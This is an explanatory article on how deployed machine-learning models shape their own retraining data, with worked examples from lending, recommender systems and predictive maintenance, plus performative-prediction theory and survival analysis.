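# How deployed machine-learning models reshape the data they are retrained on

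## What a data feedback loop is and how it changes retraining

A machine-learning model is a program that turns a description of a case into a prediction. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it does this, come from past examples rather than a programmer. For example, a bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will default gathers old loans, each with inputs (income, credit score, existing debts) and a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict (here, "defaulted" or "repaid"). Training means searching for the parameters that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. Deployment means using the model on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some months later, because borrowers and the economy have changed, the bank retrains the model by fitting the parameters again with newer loans in the data.

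The textbook account of training assumes that all the examples come from one fixed distribution, which the model's predictions don't affect. That is nearly true for a weather forecast, but it stops being true for the bank as soon as a loan officer acts on a score. If the model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, the bank may turn her down, in which case it never sees whether she would have repaid and her file has no label. Or it may lend to her at a higher interest rate, which raises her monthly payments and her chance of missing them. A year later, the bank trains a new model on its loan records, which either leave her out or contain a default that the interest rate helped to cause. The bank then uses the new model's scores to decide on the next applicants, which changes the records again.

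A data feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's output changes the data later used to train that model or its successor.

When a deployed model gets worse, engineers usually speak of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) separates drift with external causes from drift that the system itself produces. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 publications, that an ageing population changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital has a model. A triage model that alters when patients arrive, however, causes drift itself. Retraining is the usual response to both kinds. It works for the ageing population because the new data describe the new patients. When the model causes the drift, retraining is a step in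 the feedback loop, and the results can range from settling quickly to swinging ever more widely.

### Direct and hidden loops

Much of the engineering vocabulary comes from Google. *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a workshop paper on the cost of maintaining deployed systems, listed hidden feedback loops among the risks. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) distinguished them from direct feedback loops.

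In a direct loop, a model influences which training data it will receive, as happens at the bank that refuses applicants. Sculley and colleagues say that teams commonly train on such data with ordinary methods, although the theoretically correct choice would be bandit algorithms, which keep trying actions other than those currently estimated to be best.

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. Suppose one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. When engineers improve the first, visitors click differently on the reviews, which changes the second system's training data. The two systems can belong to different companies. If an investment firm improves its stock-price model, or introduces a bug into it, the firm's trades move the prices that a rival firm's model depends on. The 2014 paper gives a more everyday example,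 which a blog post of the same name, *Machine Learning* (2016), quotes. A model predicts how often readers will click on a news headline, and a new module uses that prediction to set the headline's font size. Larger type draws more clicks, which raise the prediction, and the module then makes the type larger again.

These examples are hypothetical, not loops measured at Google, though the papers draw on years of running such systems. The papers are more specific about how loops form. A team writes its model's predictions to a shared log, and other teams, short of time, start using the log as an input without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these users undeclared consumers. The model's owners then cannot trace the loop, because part of it runs through software they do not know about.

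From here on, "hidden loop" means any loop that its operators neither record nor monitor, whether it runs through one system or several. This is broader than Google's definition. For example, a lender that keeps no log of the applicants its model turned away has a direct loop in Google's sense, but the loop is also hidden under the broader definition.

Sculley and colleagues warn that feedback loops of every kind are harder to detect when they act gradually, as may happen when a team updates its model infrequently. If engineers retrain a model every hour, an odd change appears soon after the release that caused it. But if they retrain once a year, the effect is spread over twelve months in which prices, staff and customers also changed, and any of those changes could plausibly explain it.

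### Four channels from prediction to training data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them into five types, based on which part of the decision process the decision feeds back into. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), includes this classification. To explain what happens to training data, it is enough to distinguish four channels, the last of which comes from the Google papers.

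The action can determine which outcomes are recorded. Employers learn how well the people they hire perform, but not how the people they reject would have performed. Police record crime where they patrol. Pagan and colleagues call this the ML model feedback loop, in which the inputs and the label join the training set only if the decision was positive. Such labels are called selective labels because they are recorded only for cases where an earlier decision allowed the outcome to be observed. When the bank refuses an applicant, it does not observe her counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if it had taken a different action.

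Censoring is a related problem. The case is in the record, but something ended the observation before the outcome could occur. If a mechanic replaces a bearing on day three, nobody can know whether it would have failed by day seven. A database entry of "no failure within seven days" is then accurate, because no failure occurred, but it misleadingly suggests that the bearing would have lasted seven days without the replacement.

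Records also become scarcer when people stop using a system. Speech assistants that work badly for non-native speakers lose those users, and later training data contain even fewer of their voices. Pagan and colleagues simulated this effect on a platform with 1,000 users and a single item to recommend. On a scale from 0 to 1, one group had an average interest in the item of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Users who got no recommendation left, and the probability that a replacement came from a given group equaled that group's current share of users. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there.

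A model can also affect the data by changing the outcome it predicts. When a bank responds to a forecast of default by charging a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. A forecast is self-defeating when acting on it makes it less likely to come true. In Fybish and Susnjak's running example, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, the staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays at home. The record shows a high-risk patient who did not return, and a model trained on enough such records will underestimate the risk that similar patients would face without that care. Pagan and colleagues note that an effect on outcomes creates a feedback loop only if those outcomes are used in training or validation. A forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling even if the model is never retrained.

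The inputs can change too. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, which the bank reads the next time she applies. An applicant can also open extra credit lines because she has heard that the model favours them, without becoming any better able to repay. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, a 2014 paper from Stanford and Google, describe a search engine that classifies results as "newsy" partly by how often people click on them. It features the newsy results, people click on what it features, and the classifier's score goes up again. (They call the example a caricature.)

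This channel can also reduce bias. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2. Recommendations produced new, accurate data on what those users liked, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared.

The fourth channel runs between two systems, as with the rival stock-price models. Wager and colleagues argue that engineers cannot list every possible feedback route in advance in large industrial systems, where networks of classifiers feed into one another. The channels can also occur together. Pagan and colleagues find all five of their types in lending alone.

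### Retraining in numbers

A small calculation shows what repeated retraining does when the forecast changes the outcome. Let

outcome = 100 + b × forecast.

b measures how strongly people react to the forecast. With b = 0, nobody reacts and the outcome is always 100. A higher forecast raises the outcome when b is positive (self-fulfilling) and lowers it when b is negative (self-defeating). The first forecast is 100. After each round, the team retrains on the outcome it just observed, so the next forecast equals that outcome. The table gives the forecast and outcome for each round, with the error (outcome minus forecast) in brackets.

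| Round | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 → 150 (50) | 100 → 50 (−50) | 100 → −50 (−150) |
| 2 | 150 → 175 (25) | 50 → 75 (25) | −50 → 175 (225) |
| 3 | 175 → 187.5 (12.5) | 75 → 62.5 (−12.5) | 175 → −162.5 (−337.5) |
| 4 | 187.5 → 193.75 (6.25) | 62.5 → 68.75 (6.25) | −162.5 → 343.75 (506.25) |
| Limit | 200 | about 67 | none |

Each error is b times the one before it. With b = 0.5, the error halves every round and the outcome climbs towards 200. With b = −0.5, the forecast alternately overshoots and undershoots, by half as much each time, and settles near 67. With b = −1.5, the forecast also alternates, but each error is 1.5 times as large as the last, so it never settles. It doesn't settle at b = 1 or b = −1 either. At b = 1 the outcome is always 100 above the forecast, and at b = −1 the forecast alternates between 100 and 0.

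If the process settles, it settles at 100/(1 − b), where the measured error is zero. In the first column, the errors fall from 50 to 25 to 12.5, so the model is getting better in one sense. But half of the final 200 exists only because of the forecast, and someone watching only the errors would miss that. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contains a far more general result of the same kind: some predictors actively shape the data, yet their predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

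Whether a loop converges depends on the strength of the reaction as well as its direction, which is the sign of b. Control engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it dampens one, while other writers use the same words for good and bad effects. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system converges, and to what. They are right that negative feedback does not guarantee stability, and the last column is an example. They also write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, which is too strong, since the first column is linear and has positive feedback but settles at 200.

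How the team retrains the model also affects whether the forecasts settle. If the team set each new forecast halfway between the last forecast and the last outcome, the forecasts would settle at 40 when b = −1.5, but they would still not settle when b = 1.5.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Write θ for the model's parameters. Ordinary theory has one data distribution D. Theirs has a distribution D(θ) for every model, namely the inputs and outcomes that appear once people act on the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a number for how badly the model does on a case Z, then the performative risk is

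PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data, and that is the whole difficulty. Retraining deals with one appearance at a time. It holds the data from the current model θₜ fixed and looks for the best parameters on them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces returns the same model, because no other model fits that data better. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, when each is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Stable and optimal models usually differ, but in the numerical example the forecast of 200 is both, because its error is zero.

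Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters move by one unit. This distance is roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward.

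If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions differ by at most εd. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, which moves the minimum of a loss with curvature γ by at most βεd/γ. So after one round of retraining, the two models are at most (εβ/γ) × d apart. If ε is smaller than γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below one and every round brings the models closer together. Repeated retraining then converges to the same model from any starting point, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least this factor each round. For the squared error in the numerical example, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, which gives the condition found above, that b must lie between −1 and 1.

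Perdomo and colleagues also show that without any one of these assumptions, retraining never converges in some cases. In their simplest example, the outcome reacts abruptly to the forecast. It is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, each as wrong as possible. A constant forecast of ½ would have a quarter of the squared error.

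"Performative Prediction" illustrates the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = +1. The stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, and 75% of the flips come up heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% come up heads. Its average squared error is still lower, about 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If heads stood for default on a loan, a lender could reduce its model's error by pushing risky borrowers towards default, and the definition of performative risk includes no penalty for doing so.

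For a strongly convex loss that changes gradually with the data, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε/γ of each other. When the data react weakly to the model (small ε), retraining therefore ends close to an optimal model. The bound widens as the reaction grows, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for ε between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining meets the condition for convergence but converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

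It is harder to say how much of this applies to a working system. The theory requires a loss that is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which most neural networks do not have. This is one reason why *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. The theory also requires that the same model, deployed twice, produce the same data both times. This does not hold on Pagan and colleagues' simulated platform, where who is on it depends on who left earlier. Perdomo and colleagues' experiments used real credit records but simulated the applicants' reactions, so ε was a setting in the simulator, whereas a bank does not know its ε. Wager and colleagues propose estimating the reaction from the live system by adding a little random noise to today's predictions and measuring how much tomorrow's predictions change in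 response.

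## Advertising and recommendation: learning from clicks on what the model chose to show

A recommender system picks a few items, such as videos, products or advertisements, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube chose videos to suggest to someone already watching one. Several algorithms first fetched a few hundred candidates. A ranking model then predicted how likely the viewer was to click on each candidate, watch it, like it or dismiss it. The system combined each candidate's predictions into one score and listed the candidates in order of score.

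The viewer's reactions become labels for the next round of training. A video she clicked on counts as a success, and one she saw but ignored counts as a failure. A video the system did not show her has no label, like the loan applicants the bank turned away. This is a direct loop, and most items go unlabeled because a page has room for only a handful out of millions. In online advertising, according to *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks* (2018), ads the system has already shown dominate the training set, and ads higher on the page supply most of the clicks.

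Those high click rates are partly deserved, since the model puts the items it predicts people will like at the top. But people also click more on whatever is at the top, regardless of its merit, because they see it first or trust the ranking. This effect is called position bias. Yan writes in *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias* that people using Google Search click on the first result ten times as often as on the tenth. Kumthekar and colleagues found that click rates on YouTube fall steadily from position 1 to position 9, which they attribute to both the items' appeal and position bias. An engineer cannot tell from the click rates alone how much each contributes.

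### How a low score can last

Suppose two videos are equally good, and viewers would click on either of them 10% of the time in first place and 5% of the time in second. The model starts with a small error, estimating 10% for video A and 9.8% for video B, so the system puts A first. After 10,000 page views, A has about 1,000 clicks and B about 500. If the team retrains on these click rates and ignores position, the new model predicts 10% for A and 5% for B. It still puts A first, so the next 10,000 page views give the same result and the model is performatively stable. If B had started 0.2 points ahead, retraining would have produced an equally stable model that ranks B first.

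The problem is worse if the page has room for only one video. A system that always shows the video with the highest estimated click rate corrects its overestimates but may never correct its underestimates. Say A got 10 clicks in its first 100 displays and B, by bad luck, got 8. The system now shows only A, so B's estimate stays at 8%. If B had got 12 clicks by good luck, the system would have shown B, and further displays would have brought its estimate down towards its true rate of 10%.

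*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes the same argument for whole platforms, where popular items become increasingly dominant. It assumes that people's tastes stay the same while the data about them get worse, but recommendations might also change the tastes.

### When interests change as well

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) presents a mathematical model of how a user's interests change as a recommender system learns from her clicks. The number μₜ(a) represents her interest in item a at time t, and is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. At each step, the system shows her some items, she clicks on some of them, the system updates its predictions, and her interests change. In the simplest case, her interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she sees it without clicking.

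Jiang and colleagues call this reinforcement of interest by repeated exposure an echo chamber. They use "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content.

The user's interests are degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The distance is ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes over all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given bound at some point, and strongly degenerate if it is certain to eventually stay above any given bound. For example, if a coin flip moved an interest up or down by 0.01 at every step, the interest would eventually pass every bound but would keep returning to its starting point. Random wandering can therefore make an interest weakly degenerate without making it strongly degenerate.

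Jiang and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for both weak and strong degeneracy, assuming that the user sees the item infinitely often. Weak degeneracy follows if her interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below that threshold. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change in interest has a limited size, and her interest rises on average by more than some fixed amount per step when it is high enough and falls on average by more than that amount when it is low enough.

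In one simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 73% at an interest of 1 and 27% at an interest of −1. If a click adds 0.01 to the interest and a display without a click subtracts 0.01, the average change per display is about +0.0046 in the first case and −0.0046 in the second, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to get stronger.

Interests can instead settle at a fixed level. In a linear version of the model, where each display changes the interest μ by kμ plus a constant, this happens if k is between −2 and 0. Someone who tires of what she sees too often might have such a k. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that studying the effect in practice requires a good proxy for them.

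If the interests do reinforce themselves, the recommender affects how fast they run away. Jiang and colleagues simulated a pool of 100 items, five of which the system showed at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders:

- Random chose items blindly.
- Oracle knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five.
- Optimal Oracle knew which interests would grow fastest and showed those.
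- UCB, a bandit algorithm, gave a bonus to items it had rarely tried.
- Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm, drew a plausible click rate for each item at random and showed the items with the highest draws.

Optimal Oracle produced the fastest degeneration, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every recommender but Random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. A more accurate model can therefore make matters worse. (Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item must go to plus or minus infinity here. But they gave about half the items a negative step size, so that clicks lower interest and ignored displays raise it. That pulls interest back towards zero.)

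Exploration means deliberately showing items the system does not currently prefer. When Jiang and colleagues explored by adding a little random noise to Oracle's scores, degeneration sped up, because some items shown by chance gained appeal faster than the original favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down again. With a fixed pool of items, degeneration still occurred, though slowly, even when recommendations were purely random.

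The other remedy is to keep adding items. A system can keep each item's displays under a fixed limit if the pool grows in proportion to time, but not if it grows more slowly than the number of displays, because the average number of displays per item then keeps rising. In the simulation, Random and UCB practically stopped degeneration when the pool grew with the square root of time, while Thompson sampling needed linear growth. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested, since new items do not help if the system does not show them.

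### Simulated users who become too similar

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) held users' tastes fixed and studied only their behaviour. They simulated communities of 100 users, added ten new items at each interval, and averaged the results over ten random starts. Each item had a fixed utility for each user, meaning how much the user would benefit from it. Users knew most of this utility beforehand, and each round they chose one item based on the utility they knew and the item's place in the ranking. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight it would have had in first place, so position bias was part of the design.

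The six recommenders used overall popularity, item attributes (content filtering), friends' choices (social filtering), patterns in the whole community's choices (matrix factorization), random order, and the true utilities, which served as the ideal. In one version, each system trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far.

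To measure homogeneity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed. If two users had each consumed ten items and shared five, the result would be 5/15, or a third. They compared this with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

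After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal for every recommender except the random one and kept increasing without a matching gain in utility. Random pairs of users also became too similar, most under the popularity system and least under content filtering. Similarity between users and inequality between items are separate effects. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized paired users about equally, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items.

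Users with lower utility generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenization can push people into worse choices. Users with unusual tastes may also be hard to model, which would cause both the lower utility and the excess overlap. Chaney and colleagues report that reweighting the training data raised utility and reduced homogeneity in a preliminary test. They also point to Bottou and colleagues' work on ad placement, which uses causal inference to avoid the problem when designing a system.

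### Corrections in production

Kumthekar and colleagues at YouTube tried to remove position bias from the ranking model by adding a small second network, which they call a shallow tower, beside the main one. The main network receives information about the viewer, the video and the context, while the shallow tower receives the position at which the video appeared and, because position bias differs between devices, the type of device. During training, the system adds the two outputs and converts the sum into a probability.

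For example, if the main network gives −2 and the first position adds 1, the sum of −1 corresponds to a click probability of 27%, compared with 12% without the position term. Training can then attribute some of the clicks to the position rather than all of them to the video. The engineers hid the position in 10% of cases to keep the model from relying on it too much. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing.

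In live tests on YouTube, the shallow tower raised the engagement metric by 0.24%. Feeding the position into the main network as an ordinary input lowered it by 0.07%, and an adversarial method, which trains the main network so that its predictions do not depend on position, raised it by 0.01%. The 0.24% gain is measurable on a site of that size, but it does not measure how far the loop had distorted the rankings. Because the method uses no random experiments and better videos tend to be higher up, the shallow tower may attribute to position some clicks that the videos earned. It also cannot help a video that the system never displays.

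*Isotonic Layer* (2026) gives a more direct measurement, from a production feed of posts. It divides observed engagement at each position by the engagement the model predicted. At position 6 the ratio was 0.848, so users engaged about 15% less than predicted. A model with a position correction raised the ratio to 0.952. The paper cautions that this ratio alone is not a sufficient measure of how well a system has removed position bias.

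Pinterest, where people browse and save images, had trouble with new items. Past engagement predicts future engagement well, so a model can come to rely on it and underrate anything without a history. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rich-get-richer effect that favoured established content providers, and a bias towards existing content throughout the system. On the related-images page, new items got through candidate retrieval at about the same rate as old ones, but the ranking model put most of them too low to be displayed. One remedy was to hide engagement figures at random during training, which made the model rely more on the content itself.

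These and other changes since 2024 contributed to a 350% increase in displays of new content. That increase mostly reflects what Pinterest decided to show. Better evidence that users benefited comes from a long-running experiment in which one group saw only content created before the experiment began. The other group also got new content, but Pinterest randomly removed an equal amount of content from that group's pool so that having more to choose from could not explain the result. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that the long-term gain in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. Some of that gain may come simply from people liking new things.

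*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. Taobao's ranking models systematically overestimated items with little data, so simply boosting rarely shown content produced no significant gain in discovery. The two findings are compatible if models underrate new items on average, but the few that reach the top of the list do so partly because the model happened to overrate them. Instead of boosting rarely shown content, Taobao reused items that the ranking model had scored highly but that had never been displayed. In live tests, users discovered 3.47% more categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end, while the 0.36% rise in total video views was not statistically significant. The method still relies on the model's own scores, so it doesn't help items that the model wrongly scores low.

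The loop can also make a replacement model look worse than it is. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe tests at the gaming platform Roblox in which a small share of users got a new model. Both models typically trained on data shaped by the old one, which still served most users. Changes to the ranking objective produced small gains in these tests and consistently larger ones after launch. They publish no figures, and other things can change between a test and a launch. In a related case involving a new thumbnail format, they suggest that creators had adapted their images to the format in the meantime.

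### Do users or algorithms narrow the choice?

Whether real recommenders narrow what people see is much less clear than the simulations suggest. According to Jiang and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that on the film site MovieLens, both the recommended items and the items users engaged with became less diverse over time. The recommender may not have caused this, since people's interests might narrow anyway. On Facebook, Bakshy and colleagues (2015) measured the effects of users' choices and the algorithm separately, and found that users' choices contributed more to echo chambers.

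*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used automated viewers to separate the effect of users' preferences from that of YouTube's recommendations. The bots first watched the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with the videos a real user had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. Users who had watched bursts of highly partisan videos went on to watch more partisan content than the bots that followed the recommendations. For these users, their own preferences therefore had a stronger effect than the algorithm. However, the comparison cannot rule out a feedback loop over months or years, because earlier recommendations may have shaped the viewing history it starts from.

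*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, that changed recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", sequences of increasingly extreme videos. The effects on political polarization were limited. Average viewing time was 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is long enough for a fair test of whether a single session changes opinions, but testing for a slow feedback loop would take far longer. The variety of videos a person watches could also shrink without changing her political opinions or how she votes.

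The largest recent experiment concerns the concentration of viewing on popular titles. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released during the study. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, but the least popular titles hardly gained.

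Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, attribute this to the amount of data. When a system has too little information about a less popular title, it falls back on a popular one, and this bias feeds the rich-get-richer loop. A better algorithm needs fewer viewings to find a title's audience, so it falls back less often. Moderately popular titles have enough viewings for this to work, while the least popular still have too few. This is good evidence against the idea that better recommenders must concentrate viewing. It also runs against Jiang and colleagues' result that more accurate models narrow a user's interests faster, although they studied one user's tastes and Netflix measured total viewing. Because both groups in the Netflix experiment had a recommender that learned from past viewing, the experiment measures the effect of 60 days of improvements. It does not measure how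 much the loop had already concentrated viewing before the experiment began.

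## Predictive maintenance: repairs that remove the failures a model learns from

Predictive maintenance means forecasting equipment failures from sensor readings, inspections and repair logs, and scheduling repairs to match. When a crew acts on a model's warning, for example by replacing a bearing, the repair censors the outcome, so the log doesn't show whether the part was about to fail. The team then takes labels from that log when it retrains the model. A recommender system has no label for a video it never displayed, whereas the machines a maintenance model flags do appear in the records, but without the failures it predicted.

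### An old problem in reliability engineering

Airlines faced this problem long before anyone trained a model on repair logs. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a book United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap (1978) told engineers to start from the consequences of each possible failure and schedule only the tasks that prevent serious failures at a reasonable cost. Howard Resnikoff wrote a companion volume on the mathematics.

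The Resnikoff conundrum is that engineers need records of failures to design a maintenance programme from statistics, but the better the programme, the fewer records it leaves of the serious failures it is meant to prevent. The consultant Daryl Mather credits the argument to the companion volume in Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)*. Companies also tend to redesign or replace equipment after a serious failure, which makes the few records they have a poor guide to the new equipment. Companies can let failures that cost little happen, so they collect plenty of data about problems that are hardly worth preventing. Mather estimates that most companies begin such a programme with about 30% hard data and 70% staff knowledge and experience.

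Nowlan and Heap proposed deciding cautiously when information is missing and revising the decisions as operating experience comes in. According to AIN (2026), aviation's later MSG-3 process lets manufacturers use data from aircraft in service to adjust the intervals between inspections. This creates a feedback loop, since the intervals affect which faults become failures, and the faults and failures affect the next intervals. But the people in this loop know why a part has no recorded failures. If an airline replaces a valve every 2,000 hours and no valve has ever failed, an engineer knows that the replacements may be the reason. A model trained on the failure log might predict that the valve would never fail even without them, unless someone includes the replacements in its data.

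*System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (Miller and Dubrawski, 2019) is a review that covers complex equipment such as airliners and truck fleets. It notes that crews service safety-critical parts before they fail, so the training data may contain few or no examples of failure.

### One thousand machines

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and 100 of them would fail in the next quarter if nobody repaired them. A model flags the 80 machines that vibrate strongly, 60 of which would fail. The crew repairs all 80, and none of them fails. Among the other 920 machines, 40 fail.

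The model's precision, the share of flagged machines that would fail without repair, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of all failing machines that it flagged, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The company can't calculate either figure, because it never sees which 60 of the 80 flagged machines would have failed. It has to decide how to label the repaired machines, and the precision and recall it measures depend on that choice.

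| Label for the 80 repaired machines | Precision | Recall | Recorded failure rate of strongly vibrating machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome without repair | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| All prevented failures | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| All false alarms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropped from the data | undefined | 0% | no records |

If the team counts every repair as a prevented failure, the records contain 120 failures, and the next model learns that strong vibration always leads to failure. The team can't detect the 20 unnecessary repairs from this data. If a later model starts flagging a kind of machine that doesn't need repair, the crew will repair those machines too, and the records will wrongly count each repair as a prevented failure.

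This convention can also make a better model score lower than the one it would replace. A replacement might flag exactly the 60 vibrating machines that would fail, plus ten of the 40 failures the old model missed. Its true precision would be 100% and its true recall 70%, both higher than the old model's. But on these records its recall would be 70 out of 120, or 58%, compared with 67% for the old model, so a team choosing between them by recall would keep the old one.

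A team can count every repair as a false alarm without meaning to. If a script labels machines by checking whether they failed within the quarter, it labels each repaired machine "no failure". The next model then associates strong vibration with safety. If the team trains only on the latest quarter, the crew stops repairing these machines, 60 of them fail, and the model after that flags them again. This alternation repeats endlessly, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of an abrupt reaction to the forecast.

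Keeping the older records slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose 80 machines start to vibrate strongly every quarter, and the records include the quarter before deployment, when 60 of them failed. The recorded failure rate for strong vibration starts at 75%, then falls to 37.5% after one quarter of repairs and 25% after two. If the crew repairs only machines with a predicted risk of at least 30%, it leaves the vibrating machines alone the next quarter. Sixty fail, the recorded rate rises to 37.5%, and repairs resume. In the long run, the recorded rate hovers around 30%, which means the crew leaves the vibrating machines alone in about two quarters out of five, and 60 fail each time.

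The company could drop the repaired machines from the training data, since nobody knows what would have happened to them without the repairs. That would leave 920 machines and 40 failures, none of a kind the old model can detect. The next model may learn something useful from these, such as that overheating is dangerous. But it would have no examples of strong vibration, so it would have to extrapolate from machines that vibrate less. Running both models would keep the old protection, but the company would have no new data to check whether vibration still predicts failure as it used to.

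### Informative censoring

Survival analysis, the standard statistical method for censored data, takes into account that a repaired machine lasted at least until the repair. In *SurvCF(t)*, Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026) report that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few complete lifetimes. They warn that discarding censored machines, or counting them as failures, wastes data and biases the estimates.

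Their model divides time into periods. Write hₜ for the probability that a machine fails in period t if it has survived until then, and Sₜ for the probability that it survives all the periods before t. Each machine contributes one factor to the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data:

- Sₜ × hₜ if the machine fails in period t
- Sₜ × (1 − hₜ) if observation ends with period t and the machine has not failed

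Training adjusts the probabilities to maximize the product of all these factors. A bearing that a mechanic pulls on day three because it is about to break contributes the same factor as a healthy bearing whose data recording happens to stop that day, if their sensor readings are the same. This is correct only if both bearings faced the same risk of failure from then on.

Standard survival analysis assumes that, among machines with the same inputs, censoring is independent of the risk of failure. Censoring that violates this assumption is called informative. Repairs triggered by a risk score are a clear example, because they target the machines most likely to fail.

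In the example of 1,000 machines, if the crew repairs the 80 flagged machines at the start of the quarter, 40 of the remaining 920 fail, and an estimate that uses no inputs puts the failure rate at 4.3% instead of 10%. If the crew had instead repaired 80 machines picked at random, it would have prevented about eight failures. About 92 of the other 920 machines would still have failed, which gives the correct 10%. The amount of censoring is the same in both cases, but only the repairs guided by risk distort the estimate. Miller and Dubrawski note that crews sometimes service equipment because a maintenance window is free rather than because failure is near. These repairs also hide failures, but they distort the estimate less.

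Adding inputs to the survival model can help. If the crew decides by vibration alone and the model includes vibration, the model compares repaired machines only with unrepaired ones that vibrate equally strongly. This requires that some of those machines were left unrepaired, and in the example the crew repaired them all. Mechanics also act on signs that no sensor records, such as an odd noise. The machines they repair are then riskier than the ones they leave alone, even when the sensor readings match.

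An intervention can also be a change in how a vehicle is operated. Karazian and colleagues' method suggests changes that would raise a vehicle's predicted remaining life, so that it can finish its duty before going to the workshop. If a driver follows the advice and the truck doesn't break down, the repair log has no entry. The sensor data would show the gentler driving, but not that a warning prompted it.

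### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

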